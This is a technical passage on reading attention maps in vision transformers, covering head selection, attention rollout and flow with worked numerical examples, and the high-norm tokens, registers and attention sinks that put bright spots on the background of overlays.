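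Long training may strengthen the effect. According to *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025), the developers of DINOv3 saw patch outputs lose local detail and become more similar to the class token as training went on. They added an objective that keeps the similarities between patches close to those from an earlier stage of training. Comparing each patch's output with the class token's output is probably a more direct way to find which patches hold global information than reading a patch-to-CLS map.

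### Weights between patches

A patch-to-patch map is drawn for one chosen patch, which the figure should mark. A ViT-B/16 has 196 such maps per head and layer, so it is easy to cherry-pick one. Caron and colleagues drew them for several reference points in each photograph, using the last layer of a DINO ViT-S/8, and found that the network separated objects.

The weights sum to 1 minus what the chosen patch gives to the class token and any registers. Some methods normalise them to sum to 1. *Puzzle* (2026), a method for labelling satellite and aerial images with CLIP, extracts the patch-to-patch block and normalises each row again. For the bottom left grass patch in the example, this turns 0.15, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.05 into 0.375, 0.125, 0.375 and 0.125. The new row is easier to compare with other rows, but it no longer shows that the patch gave 60% of its attention to the class token. The chosen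 patch's weight on itself can also be the largest in the map, as it is for the face, and leaving that cell out before rescaling makes the others easier to see.

The small table doesn't support the common reading that the model knows the face and body belong together because the face attends to the body. In every patch's row, the two highest patch weights are on the patch itself and on the patch directly above or below it. A head that made every patch attend up and down its own column, whatever the picture showed, could produce the same pattern. Such heads exist, including some that attend to a fixed offset from each patch. A photograph with the dog lying across the bottom row would help, because the face should now attend sideways if the head groups by content. Mirroring the original photograph wouldn't help, because the dog would still fill a column. With a larger grid, it also helps to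 choose two patches far apart on the same object and one nearby patch on the background.

Grouping can fail badly, as it does in CLIP. Many researchers want to use CLIP for open-vocabulary segmentation, or labelling every patch by comparing its token with the names of classes, including classes the model has no training labels for. Zhou, Xia and colleagues explain in their 2024 survey, *Image Segmentation in Foundation Model Era*, that CLIP recognises objects well but locates them poorly because it learns descriptions of whole images that don't vary with position. A second reason may be that the image encoder's output comes from the class token, so training never directly shapes what the patches gather from one another in the last layer. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same is true of DINO, whose patches group much better.

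MaskCLIP, one of the methods in the survey, replaces the last attention table with an identity matrix, so each patch gathers information only from itself. This made the patches easier to label, raising CLIP's mIoU on COCO-Stuff, a segmentation benchmark, by 11%.

Later methods put a different table in its place. SCLIP compares queries with queries and keys with keys, and adds the two results:

softmax(QQᵀ) + softmax(KKᵀ)

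CLIPSurgery compares values with values. NACLIP compares keys with keys and favours nearby patches. *Target Refocusing via Attention Redistribution for Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (2025) groups SCLIP with methods that build the new table from CLIP's own vectors, while other methods take the similarities from a different model. *Plug-in Feedback Self-adaptive Attention in CLIP for Training-free Open-Vocabulary Segmentation* (2025) reports that both kinds match related regions better than the original attention. But it also points out that segmentation depends on the final predictions, so its method feeds those back into the attention.

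Part of the trouble is that certain patches receive attention from all over the image. *Rethinking the Global Knowledge of CLIP in Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (2025) calls them global tokens and attributes them to the way CLIP is trained. They make a patch-to-patch map look much the same whichever patch one chooses, which is easy to see by drawing the maps for two unrelated patches side by side. Comparing queries with queries doesn't solve every problem. According to *CorrCLIPv2* (2026), CLIP's patch vectors are incoherent enough to link patches of different classes, so the method allows attention only within regions drawn by a separate mask generator.

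An overlay made from one of these replacement tables may look much better than CLIP's own. But an unmodified CLIP never uses that table, so the picture shows how similar its patch vectors are, not how its patches exchanged information. *Puzzle* uses separate matrices for CLIP's attention and for visual similarity according to a second model. The same caution applies to DINO. Zhou and colleagues describe several methods that find objects by comparing patch keys, because keys locate objects better than queries or values do. The caption of an overlay made this way should say that it shows key similarity.

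### How the type of training changes the maps

The broadest comparison of training methods is now several years old. Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Matters*, compared six versions of ViT-B/16:

| Type of training | Models |
|---|---|
| labels or captions | a classifier trained on ImageNet, and CLIP |
| matching different views of an image | DINO and MoCo-v3 |
| reconstructing hidden parts of an image | MAE and BEiT |

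For every layer, they made masks from the CLS-to-patch maps as Caron and colleagues did, keeping 60% of the weight. They also made masks from the average of all the patches' maps. In the small table, averaging the four patch rows gives 0.11 for each grass patch, 0.24 for the face and 0.21 for the body, so the average picks out the whole dog, while the class token's row picks out the face. They scored both kinds of mask against object outlines in 5,294 images from PartImageNet, again using the best head in each layer.

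The masks from MoCo-v3, MAE and BEiT matched the objects about as well as DINO's did. For the ImageNet classifier and CLIP, the match dropped sharply around the middle of the network, where a few patches in seemingly arbitrary places began to receive most of the attention across heads and layers. Averaged patch maps were generally about as good as CLS-to-patch maps, except for CLIP, whose averaged maps improved greatly in the last layer.

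That is consistent with the finding that CLIP's patches don't group by meaning. An averaged map scores well if most patches attend to the main object, even if they all attend to the same part of it, but segmentation into classes needs each patch to attend to patches of its own class.

MAE is trained with no objective on the class token, yet its CLS-to-patch maps outline objects about as well as DINO's. A good outline is therefore no evidence that the class token contributes to the model's output. Photographs also tend to have their subject in the middle, so a head that simply preferred the centre would score better than it should in tests of how well maps outline objects. Walmer and colleagues found blobs at the centre when they averaged the late maps of DINO and MoCo-v3 over 5,000 ImageNet images.

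All six training methods date from 2022 or earlier, so the ranking is a poor guide to newer models. It is still true that a classifier trained with labels may produce a worse-looking overlay than DINO without being worse at its task.

### Models without a class row

Some vision transformers have no class token and classify from the average of the final patch tokens. For these, the closest substitute is the average weight that each patch receives from all patches, which is the same average that Walmer and colleagues used. It follows from the attention formula. If a head updates each patch i with the sum of A_ij v_j over all j, the average update over the N patches is

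u = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + … + a_N v_N, where a_j = (A_1j + A_2j + … + A_Nj) / N

The column averages a_j therefore serve the same purpose as the class token's row in other models. The match is only approximate, because the residual connection also carries each patch's old vector into the final average, so a patch with an a_j of zero can still contribute to the answer. The MLP then changes every token before the network averages them.

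An easy mistake is to average each row of the attention matrix instead of each column. Each row sums to 1, so every patch gets 1/N, apart from rounding errors. Min-max scaling then stretches those errors into a speckled pattern that looks like a noisy attention map.

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) uses column averages, also averaged over heads, for Swin and the Pyramid Vision Transformer (PVT). Both designs need extra care.

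Swin computes attention separately inside windows. If a window is 7 patches wide, each table is 49 by 49, and the column averages within every window sum to 1. A window of empty sky therefore has the same total brightness as one with the dog in it, so the map can only compare patches within a window. Drawing the window borders on the overlay makes this clear. Every second layer shifts the windows, and the script has to undo the shift before drawing. In the usual configuration for 224-pixel images, the grid has shrunk to 7 by 7 by the last stage, so one window covers the whole image. This makes the last stage the best place to look for something like a class row, though each cell is 32 pixels wide.

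In PVT, every patch attends to a shrunken grid of keys and values. In the first stage for a 224-pixel image, 3,136 patches typically attend to only 49 merged cells, so the attention table is 3,136 by 49. Averaging each column gives 49 numbers, which belong on a 7 by 7 grid. A script that expects a square table will stop with an error or, worse, average over the wrong dimension and draw a flat map at the full 56 by 56.

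Linear attention never builds the table. It applies a function φ to the queries and keys, and sums over the keys and values before the queries come in. The weights it implies are

A_ij = φ(q_i)·φ(k_j) / (φ(q_i)·φ(k_1) + … + φ(q_i)·φ(k_N))

A script can compute these weights from the captured queries and keys. If φ is never negative, as with the commonly used ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), the weights are shares that sum to 1 along each row, and the column averages work as before. Otherwise some weights can be negative, and they can't be shown sensibly with a transparency mask. Designs of this kind often add convolutions, which also mix neighbouring patches, but the weights don't include that mixing.

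A few models also have a usable row of attention weights in their pooling layer. In the attention pooling that Zhou and colleagues describe for CLIP, the average of all patch tokens forms a single query, which attends to the patches to produce the image's final representation. The query's weights sum to 1 over the tokens it attends to, and you can draw and read them like a CLS-to-patch map.

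## Which head and layer to show, and how to combine them

A ViT-B/16 computes 144 CLS-to-patch maps for one photograph, and they can look very different from one another. An overlay shows one of them or a mixture of several.

### One head, the mean or the maximum

Suppose that three heads in one layer give these class-token weights for the small picture of the dog on the lawn:

| | top left (grass) | top right (face) | bottom left (grass) | bottom right (body) |
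|---|---|---|---|---|
| head 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| head 2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| head 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| mean | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| maximum | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

A single-head overlay can highlight the face, the grass or the body, depending on which head is shown, and does not highlight the other two.

The mean weights still sum to 1, so all the scalings for a single head work on them too. But averaging hides disagreement between heads. Although each head gives one patch at least twice the weight of any other, in the mean the face, the body and one patch of grass are within 0.03 of one another, so the overlay highlights three quarters of the picture.

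The maximum keeps the peaks, but its four values sum to 1.45, so a 60% mask makes as little sense here as it does for a patch-to-CLS map. The maximum also doesn't show how many heads attend strongly to a bright patch. The bottom left grass patch is the brightest because of head 2 alone, while the body looks only about half as bright even though it gets at least 0.20 from each of the three heads.

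A vision transformer combines its heads' outputs with a learned matrix, which can amplify one head and almost cancel another. Averaging the heads' attention maps therefore doesn't match how the network combines them. *GMAR* (2025) objects to plain averaging for a similar reason, that it dilutes the informative heads, and weights the heads by gradients instead.

Which heads matter also depends on the photograph. *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* (2023) scored the importance of every head in four pretrained models and found that the scores varied more from image to image in the higher layers. For a photograph of a macaw, two heads in the first layer and one in the last stood out. One of the first-layer heads was important because of the class token's attention to itself, which overlays leave out.

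The safest display for checking a model is a row of small panels showing every head of one layer on the same fixed scale. If there is room for only one picture, the mean over heads is easier to defend than the maximum, provided the caption gives the number of heads averaged.

### Picking the best-looking head

If someone draws all the heads for each photograph and keeps whichever one outlines the object best, almost any model will look as if it finds the object.

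Suppose a head has a 1 in 20 chance of matching the object by luck. Among 12 independent heads, the chance that at least one matches is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Among all 144 heads it is above 99.9%. Real heads are not independent, so the true figures are lower, but searching more heads still makes a lucky match more likely. A fair comparison therefore also picks the best head of an untrained network, as Caron and colleagues did when they scored the best head of every model.

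Using one head throughout is better, but the problem remains if somebody chose that head because its maps look good. *When Geometry Aligns* (2026) takes all its attention maps from Head 0 of the selected layer, because a preliminary inspection had shown compact activation on foreground objects and little scatter in the background. That is a reasonable way to make the effect of an intervention visible, but the maps aren't evidence that the model locates objects, because the head was chosen for seeming to do so.

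The choice of head matters more when heads specialise. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) shows a photograph of donuts in front of a box. In the original DINOv2, every head attends at least partly to the box. After training with two extra objectives that make heads specialise by region, several heads concentrate on individual donuts, and another covers the box while avoiding the donuts. Someone could therefore choose one head's map to argue that this model ignores the background, or another's to argue that it relies on it.

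The head should be chosen on one set of photographs and the overlays drawn on another. The caption should give the rule for choosing the head.

### Heads that follow position

Some heads produce much the same map whatever the photograph contains. They can do this because the position vectors added to the tokens let a head match tokens by position alone. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that the learned position vectors of nearby patches are similar, as are those of patches in the same row or column.

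Prisma, the toolkit from Joseph and colleagues, includes a viewer for attention heads. In 2024, its developers used an early version on a model with 49 patches and a class token, which gives a 50 by 50 attention matrix. They described the first layer's heads as extremely geometric and named three of them. The corner head attends to the corners of the image, the edges head attends to its borders, and the modulus head has a pattern that repeats at regular intervals along the list of patches. On a grid seven patches wide, every seventh patch in the list lies in the same column, so a repeating stripe in the matrix can correspond to a single column of the image. These were first impressions from a handful of plots, but an edges head would highlight the border of a photograph whatever its subject. If a dog happens to stand at the border, the overlay will look as if the head had detected the dog.

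Walmer and colleagues found positional heads more systematically. They took the patch-to-patch maps for 5,000 ImageNet images, shifted each map so that the gathering patch lay at the centre, and averaged them. Image content varies between photographs and largely averages out, so the remaining pattern comes from position. Some heads attend almost entirely to the patch itself, some to a soft neighbourhood around it, and some to a strip along its row or column. Others, found in all six models, attend to a spot a fixed distance above, below or beside it. Walmer and colleagues think a transformer needs these offset heads to test whether one feature lies directly next to another in a given direction, which a convolution does automatically.

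Mean attention distance puts a number on how far a head reaches. For each patch, it averages the distance to all the patches, weighted by attention, and then averages over the patches:

D = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_j a_ij d_ij

Here d_ij is the distance between patches i and j on the grid, and a_ij is the patch-to-patch weight after dropping the class token and rescaling each row to sum to 1. Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, use this form and divide the distances by the grid's diagonal, so D lies between 0 and 1.

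For the dog on the lawn, the attention table in the comparison of CLS-to-patch and patch-to-CLS maps gives a mean attention distance of D = 0.60 patch widths, or about 10 pixels with 16-pixel patches. Uniform attention on the same 2 by 2 grid would give 0.85. The code by Gosthipaty and Paul drops the class token without rescaling the remaining weights, although a comment in it assumes that they sum to 1. It would return 0.40 for this table instead of 0.60. Without rescaling, a head whose patches mostly attend to the class token looks more local than it is.

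A head with a small D could attend to one neighbour or evenly to a dozen, so Santiago Toledo and Martínez pair the distance with entropy, which is 0 if a patch gives all its attention to one patch and 1 if it spreads its attention evenly across all patches. The distance shows how far away a head's attention lands, but not where. Since it comes from the patches' rows, it describes the class token's row only indirectly.

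Training changes these distances a lot. Santiago Toledo and Martínez trained a small model on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with and without modern training tricks. The most local head had a distance of 0.316 without them and 0.008 with them, where uniform attention on their 8 by 8 grid would give 0.42. In further runs, they traced the change to CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another. Every version with CutMix had a head at 0.024 or below, and no version without it had one below 0.21. Head 3 of one model may therefore have no counterpart in another model of the same design, so a head number copied from someone else's figure is meaningful only if the weights are also the same.

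### Early and late layers

In the first layer, each token holds information only from its own patch, so an attention map places each weight on the patch it applies to. But the class token's query there is the same for every image, so the map only shows which patches match a fixed query.

In the last layer, the class token's row feeds directly into the prediction, but by then the patch tokens have mixed information with one another. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) compared each token in the final layer with every part of the input. Tokens most resembled the input at their own position, though tokens at the edge of the image also resembled other parts of the edge. Drawing last-layer weights at the patches' original positions is therefore a fair approximation for such models.

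How attention distance changes with depth varies between models. Raghu and colleagues found a mix of local and global heads in the lowest layers and only global heads in the highest. In the six models that Walmer and colleagues compared, the distance fell around layers 3 to 6. It then rose again in the models trained with labels, captions or different views of an image, while MAE and BEiT kept some local heads to the last layer.

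In all six models, the overlap with objects levelled off in the middle layers, 3 to 6. The later maps of the ImageNet classifier and CLIP match objects poorly, although the features in those layers kept improving. For these two models, a map from layer 5 will usually outline the object better than one from layer 12, but it shows only what the class token gathered about halfway through the network, with seven layers still to come. A figure can show both maps, labelled with their layer numbers. Averaging the maps over all layers blurs the signal, as Chefer and colleagues point out, and treats layers that do different things alike.

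### Rollout

A last-layer attention map doesn't show how earlier layers mixed information between patches. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed attention rollout to account for this mixing in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*.

The derivation starts from a simplified layer. It leaves out the value matrices, the normalisation and the MLP, and treats attention as if it mixed the tokens themselves. Because of the residual connection, a layer then turns the tokens z into

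z + Az = (A + I)z

where I is the identity matrix, with 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, and A is the attention matrix averaged over the heads. Each row of A + I sums to 2, so halving it gives shares that sum to 1. Applying this layer after layer amounts to multiplying the matrices:

R_l = 0.5 (A_l + I) R_(l−1), with R_0 = I

Row i of R_l estimates how much of each input token has ended up in token i after layer l. The overlay uses the class token's row after the last layer.

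Suppose a network has two layers and three tokens: the class token, patch a and patch b. Rows and columns are in that order.

```
A1 = [0.2  0.6  0.2]      A2 = [0.2  0.8  0.0]
     [0.0  0.5  0.5]           [0.2  0.6  0.2]
     [0.0  0.2  0.8]           [0.0  0.4  0.6]

0.5(A1 + I) = [0.6  0.3   0.1 ]      0.5(A2 + I) = [0.6  0.4  0.0]
              [0.0  0.75  0.25]                    [0.1  0.8  0.1]
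              [0.0  0.1   0.9 ]                    [0.0  0.2  0.8]
```

After the first layer, R_1 is the matrix on the lower left. For the class row of R_2, the class row on the lower right supplies the multipliers for the rows of R_1:

0.6 × [0.6, 0.3, 0.1] + 0.4 × [0, 0.75, 0.25] + 0 × [0, 0.1, 0.9] = [0.36, 0.48, 0.16]

Patch b gets 0.16, although the class token gives it no weight in the last layer, so a last-layer overlay would show it as completely dark. The class token attended to b directly in the first layer, and the part carried over through the last layer contributes 0.06 (0.6 × 0.1). Patch a also attended to b in the first layer, and the class token then attended to a in the last, which contributes the other 0.10 (0.4 × 0.25).

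Implementations differ in ways that rarely matter. For example, Chefer and colleagues write rollout with I + A without halving the sum, which multiplies a 12-layer result by 4,096 but doesn't change the picture once you divide by the maximum. The order of multiplication does matter, and the last layer's matrix must be on the left. Reversing the order in the example gives [0.39, 0.50, 0.11], which also sums to 1 and looks just as plausible. Chefer and colleagues number layers from the output backwards, so copying their formula into code that counts from the input reverses the order.

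The original evidence for rollout comes from text. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input word in turn with a placeholder and measured how much the prediction changed. Across 2,000 sentences, the rank correlation between these changes and the class token's weights was 0.29 for last-layer attention and 0.71 for rollout, but plain first-layer attention reached 0.69. On a larger language model for judging sentiment, they compared the weights with gradients instead. The correlation was 0.09 for last-layer attention and 0.13 for rollout, so neither was of much use.

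Rollout is still common for images. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026), which trains vision transformers to match human attention, uses rollout because last-layer maps and layer averages treat each layer separately and may misrepresent what accumulates in the class token.

### What rollout assumes

Rollout weights a token's existing content and the information it gathers equally, in every layer and for every token. Raghu and colleagues measured the actual proportions in a ViT-B/16 by dividing the length of the vector on the residual path by the length of the vector the layer adds to it. In the first half of the network, the class token passed through mostly unchanged, while the patches took in a lot from each layer. In the second half, this reversed. Rollout therefore probably overstates how much the class token gathers in early layers and how much the patches exchange in late ones.

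The overlay depends on how much of each layer's output we assume comes from attention. In the example, patch b is a third as bright as patch a when attention contributes half. It would be a fifth as bright if attention contributed only 20% in each layer, and 85% as bright if attention contributed everything. Rola (2026) notes in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* that DINOv2 also scales the output of each step by learned factors, so one half isn't exactly right for that model either.

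Rollout averages the heads, so the problem from the three-head table recurs in all 12 layers. Like raw attention, it ignores the values and the MLP. Chefer and colleagues object that rollout can't separate evidence for a class from evidence against it, since every weight is positive, and they found that it often highlights irrelevant tokens. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, its maps were stable but located objects poorly.

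Rollout also tends to blur, because multiplying matrices whose rows sum to 1 makes the rows more alike. Rola measures this with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the summed absolute difference between the two most different rows. It is 1 if those rows put their weight on entirely different tokens and 0 if all rows are the same. In the example it is 0.8 after one layer and 0.61 after two. The coefficient of a product can't exceed the product of the coefficients, so 12 layers at 0.8 each would leave at most 0.07. The class token's row would then be almost the same as any patch's row, and the overlay would show which tokens the whole network drew on, with little specific to the class token. Drawing the rollout row of a corner patch beside the class token's row makes this easy to see.

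Skipping some layers in rollout reduces the blur. *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* (Im, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model on a phone-like device to decide which parts of an image to send to a larger model on a server. The paper multiplies the matrices of only a selected range of layers, and reports more accurate estimates of relevance than with last-layer attention, full rollout or a gradient-weighted version. The range of layers is one more choice to make, and choosing it by looking at the maps can introduce the same selection effect as choosing a head that way.

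### Attention flow

In the same paper, Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the network as a system of pipes, with a token at every joint and the weights from 0.5(A + I) as the capacities. An input patch's score is the largest amount that can flow between it and the class token in the last layer. The narrowest pipe limits the flow along a single route, whereas rollout multiplies the weights along it.

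In the example, the two routes to b can carry 0.1 and 0.25, for a total of 0.35. Patch a gets 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, and the class token itself gets 0.6. These scores don't sum to 1 because the method computes each token's maximum flow separately. Patch b is half as bright as a, compared with a third under rollout. Flow tends to spread its scores over a set of important tokens in this way, while rollout gives sharper contrasts. In the verb experiment, the two methods were nearly level in the last layer, at 0.70 and 0.71, but flow was ahead in the middle layers.

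Most work on images does not use attention flow because it takes too much computing time. According to Abnar and Zuidema, computing time for d layers and n tokens grows as d × n² for rollout and d² × n⁴ for flow. With 12 layers and 197 tokens, these come to roughly 466,000 and 217 billion. Chefer and colleagues left flow out of their experiments for this reason.

### Filtering the maps statistically

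Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, accept that attention maps are noisy and try to clean them up. Their method computes rollout separately for each head number, so that it multiplies head 1 of every layer together, then head 2, and so on. For each of the 12 resulting tables, it calculates the mean and the standard deviation of the entries and keeps only those at or above

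mean + K × standard deviation

Entries that pass become 1 and the rest become 0. The method then weights each of the 12 filtered tables by the largest value it had before filtering, adds them up, and reads the class token's row. This is meant to keep a head with a flat, uninformative map from diluting a head with a few strong peaks.

K determines which entries are kept. If the two-layer example were one head's rollout, the whole table would have a mean of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.24. With K = 0.5, the threshold is 0.46, and only patch a remains in the class token's row. With K = 1, the threshold is 0.58, and the row is empty because the largest entries lie on the diagonal, where the residual connection adds weight.

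The reported gains over plain rollout are modest. On photographs of Mexican buildings, the maps' correlation with where people looked rose from 0.41 to 0.45, with a standard deviation between images of 0.17. Removing the highlighted regions step by step also lowered the model's score slightly faster with the filtered maps.

Multiplying same-numbered heads across layers has a weakness that the filter can't fix. Head numbers are arbitrary because each layer mixes the outputs of all its heads before the next layer starts. If you renumbered the heads in one layer and reordered its output matrix to match, every prediction would stay the same, but the method would return a different map. Ordinary rollout would return the same map because it averages the heads first.

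## Bright patches in empty background

Many overlays show a few intense spots on sky or a blank wall, while the rest of the map, including the object, is nearly black. Suppose a ViT-B/16 processes a photograph of a dog under a clear sky. In the last layer, the class token gives 0.10 of its attention to itself, 0.30 to a single sky patch and 0.015 to each of the 20 patches that show the dog. The other 175 patches share the remaining 0.30, or about 0.0017 each. Dividing by the maximum gives the sky patch an opacity of 1 and each dog patch 0.05, so the dog barely shows up in the overlay.

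The dog patches together get as much attention as the sky patch, and each dog patch gets almost nine times as much as an ordinary background patch. The dog therefore looks dark partly because of the scaling. But the weight on the sky patch is real, and someone who takes the overlay at face value would conclude that the model recognised the dog by a piece of sky.

### Tokens with very long vectors

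Walmer and colleagues found such spots in 2022, in the middle layers of an ImageNet classifier and of CLIP. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues gave the first detailed account a year later, in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023). They had noticed that LOST, a method that finds objects without labels by comparing patch features, worked well with DINO but poorly with its successor, DINOv2, even though DINOv2 produced good features for tasks such as segmentation.

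The two models differed in the norms of their patch tokens. A token's norm is the length of its vector, calculated as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In DINOv2-g, the largest version, most patch tokens had an output norm between 0 and 100, but a small separate group, absent in DINO, had much larger norms. Darcet and colleagues set a cutoff of 150 by hand, and 2.37% of the tokens exceeded it, which would be about six of the 256 patches in a 224-pixel image.

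These high-norm tokens mostly occur on patches that look like their neighbours, such as plain background. They are also more common near the border of the picture, where photographs tend to show background. In DINOv2-g, they stand out from about layer 15 of 40 and appear only after a third of training. Darcet and colleagues compared six sizes of DINOv2 and found these tokens only in the three largest.

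To find out what the tokens contain, Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's finished vectors as input. If a probe can predict something from a vector, the vector contains information about it. They trained one probe to predict a token's position in the image, and others to classify the whole image from one randomly chosen patch token, either normal or high-norm.

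| Probe accuracy, DINOv2-g (%) | Normal patch token | High-norm token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| position in the image | 41.7 | 22.8 | – |
| image class, Aircraft | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| image class, ImageNet | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |

High-norm tokens contain less information about their own position than normal tokens do, and a probe reconstructs their pixels less accurately. But on Aircraft, a dataset of aircraft types, a classifier given a single high-norm token identifies the image almost as well as one given the class token. The gap in accuracy between high-norm and normal tokens is much smaller on ImageNet, though it was wider when Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated the test (68.3% for high-norm tokens and 50.0% for normal ones).

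Darcet and colleagues concluded that a large, well-trained model learns which patches are redundant and reuses their tokens to store and process information about the whole image. On this account, the bright spot lies on the sky because that patch is redundant and the model has reused its token.

### Registers trained into the model

To give the model spare tokens that don't belong to any patch, Darcet and colleagues added registers, which start from learned vectors and take part in every layer. The network discards them at the end. They retrained DINOv2, OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) and DeiT-III (which learns from labels) with registers, and the high-norm patch tokens disappeared in all three. In DINOv2, the registers had high norms instead, and a probe on a single register identified aircraft about as well as a probe on the old high-norm tokens had.

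One register was enough to remove the visible spots, but Darcet and colleagues used four, which add less than 2% to the computation. DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy rose from 84.3% to 84.8%.

Object discovery with LOST changed much more for some models. The scores below are the percentage of PASCAL VOC 2007 images in which LOST correctly located an object.

| Model | Without registers | With registers |
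|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 35.3 | 55.4 |
| DeiT-III | 11.7 | 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 38.8 | 37.1 |

Even with registers, DINOv2 stayed below the original DINO's 61.9. OpenCLIP's score fell slightly with registers, even though they removed its spots too. The reason may be that Darcet and colleagues ran LOST on OpenCLIP's value vectors. Without registers, the spots appeared in maps of the model's keys and queries but not in maps of its values. OpenCLIP's value matrix seems to filter out whatever makes these tokens unusual, so LOST had little room to improve when the spots were removed.

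Registers have since become a standard part of some models, including DINOv3. The DINOv3 paper reports that four registers eliminated the high-norm patches in a 7-billion-parameter version, while an alternative method that changed the attention step left some.

### Moving the spots

Retraining a large model is expensive. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of the spots inside already trained models and found a way to control them. They mostly analyzed an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16.

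They first recorded the largest patch norm after every attention step and every MLP, averaged over 1,000 images. The norm jumped after one MLP about halfway through the network. The class token's attention to single patches rose sharply just after that, so the long vector appears before the bright spot.

They then examined the neurons of that MLP, the intermediate numbers it computes for each token. At the patch with the highest norm, fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active. Maps of these neurons' activity matched the positions of all the high-norm tokens in an image, not only the strongest one.

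Jiang and colleagues then used an automatic search to find the neurons responsible. For every neuron in the layers before the jump, they averaged the activity at positions with an output norm above 75, and they kept the ten neurons with the highest averages. They call these register neurons.

In the key experiment, Jiang and colleagues edited these neurons while the model was processing an image. For each neuron, they took its highest activity anywhere in the image, assigned that value to a patch they chose, and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The long vector and the class token's attention moved to the chosen patch. They could also place several spots at once and arrange them in the shape of a heart. The same edit on randomly chosen neurons did nothing, even with the register neurons' high activity values. In DINOv2-L, the method worked with 45 neurons.

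The chosen position can be outside the image. Jiang and colleagues added an extra token that starts as a row of zeros and moved the activity there. This test-time register cleared the spots from the attention maps without any training, and OpenCLIP's accuracy at matching ImageNet photographs with class names stayed at 71.3%. The overlay can therefore change drastically while the model performs just as well, which makes it hard to explain a prediction by pointing at the bright patches.

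The model also seems to lose most of the content of a patch that has a bright spot. CLIP can misclassify an object if someone writes the name of another object on it. Such attacks succeeded 50.5% of the time, but only 7.5% after Jiang and colleagues moved the spots onto the writing. Painting over the writing in the image instead gave almost the same rate, 7.6%.

The long vectors still do something useful. When Jiang and colleagues set the register neurons to zero everywhere, accuracy fell from 71.3% to 55.6%. They fully restored it by giving every attention head one additional key and value, averaged over 1,000 images and kept fixed. The other tokens apparently need nearly the same thing from the spot for every photograph. This complicates the idea that the spots are a memory for the image. Darcet and colleagues' probes show that the spot tokens contain information about the image, but OpenCLIP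 can classify images without using that information. It may still matter for other tasks. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation*, found that the features of test-time registers correlate moderately with a photograph's coarse structure, and used them to improve an image generator slightly.

Cleaner maps don't always match objects better. Jiang and colleagues turned mean last-layer maps into masks for 4,276 ImageNet photographs with known object outlines. For OpenCLIP, adding a register at test time raised the mean overlap with the outlines from 34.7 to 40.0 but lowered the share of correctly labelled pixels from 76.0% to 74.2%. For DINOv2, it barely changed the overlap, from 38.3 to 38.9. The DINOv2 trained with registers had a lower overlap, 33.9, but labelled more pixels correctly (91.4%, compared with 87.6%).

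### Why attention collects on a few tokens

An attention sink is a token that draws a large share of attention from many other tokens. Language models have them too, often at the first word. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, the usual explanation is that softmax makes a head distribute its full weight even if no token holds anything relevant. The surplus tends to collect on a few uninformative tokens.

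The survey gives a rule for finding sinks, which needs adapting for images. Token j is a sink if its column sum exceeds the average column sum by some factor τ:

A_1j + A_2j + … + A_Lj > τ × (average column sum)

Because each row sums to 1, the column sums average 1, and none can exceed L, the number of tokens. The τ of 1,000 mentioned in the survey could therefore never flag anything in a ViT-B/16 with 197 tokens. A τ of 20 would flag tokens that receive, on average, more than about a tenth of every token's attention.

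Jiang and colleagues found that register neurons write large numbers into the same few entries of a token's vector. Each layer rescales the tokens before it computes queries and keys, so a vector's length alone can't attract attention. But the large entries probably still dominate after rescaling, so the token's key points in much the same direction whatever the photograph shows.

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, show that sinks that look identical in an attention map can have two different functions. If a sink's value vector is close to zero, a head that attends to it adds almost nothing to the token being updated, so the head is effectively switched off for that token. If the value vector has an ordinary length, the head adds roughly the same vector to every token that attends to the sink, which they call broadcast.

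DINOv2-g has both kinds of sink. Most sinks in the early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth as long as usual, while those in deeper layers had value vectors of ordinary length. Replacing a switch-off sink's value with zero hardly changed the final patch tokens, but replacing it with an ordinary value did. For broadcast sinks, zeroing the value clearly changed the tokens, and inserting an ordinary value changed them much more than inserting the sink value from a different photograph. This agrees with Jiang and colleagues' finding that a fixed key and value can replace the spot.

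In the three models where Fesser and colleagues traced sinks across layers, the class token is the main sink in the early layers and patches take over later. Sinks also form only in certain heads. In DINOv2-L, some heads had a sink for nearly 80% of images while neighbouring heads never had one, so one head's overlay can be full of bright spots and the next head's can have none.

Registers don't eliminate the sinks. In the DINOv2-g trained with registers, both kinds were still present, but most had moved to the registers, where an overlay of the patches doesn't show them.

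### Spots without long vectors

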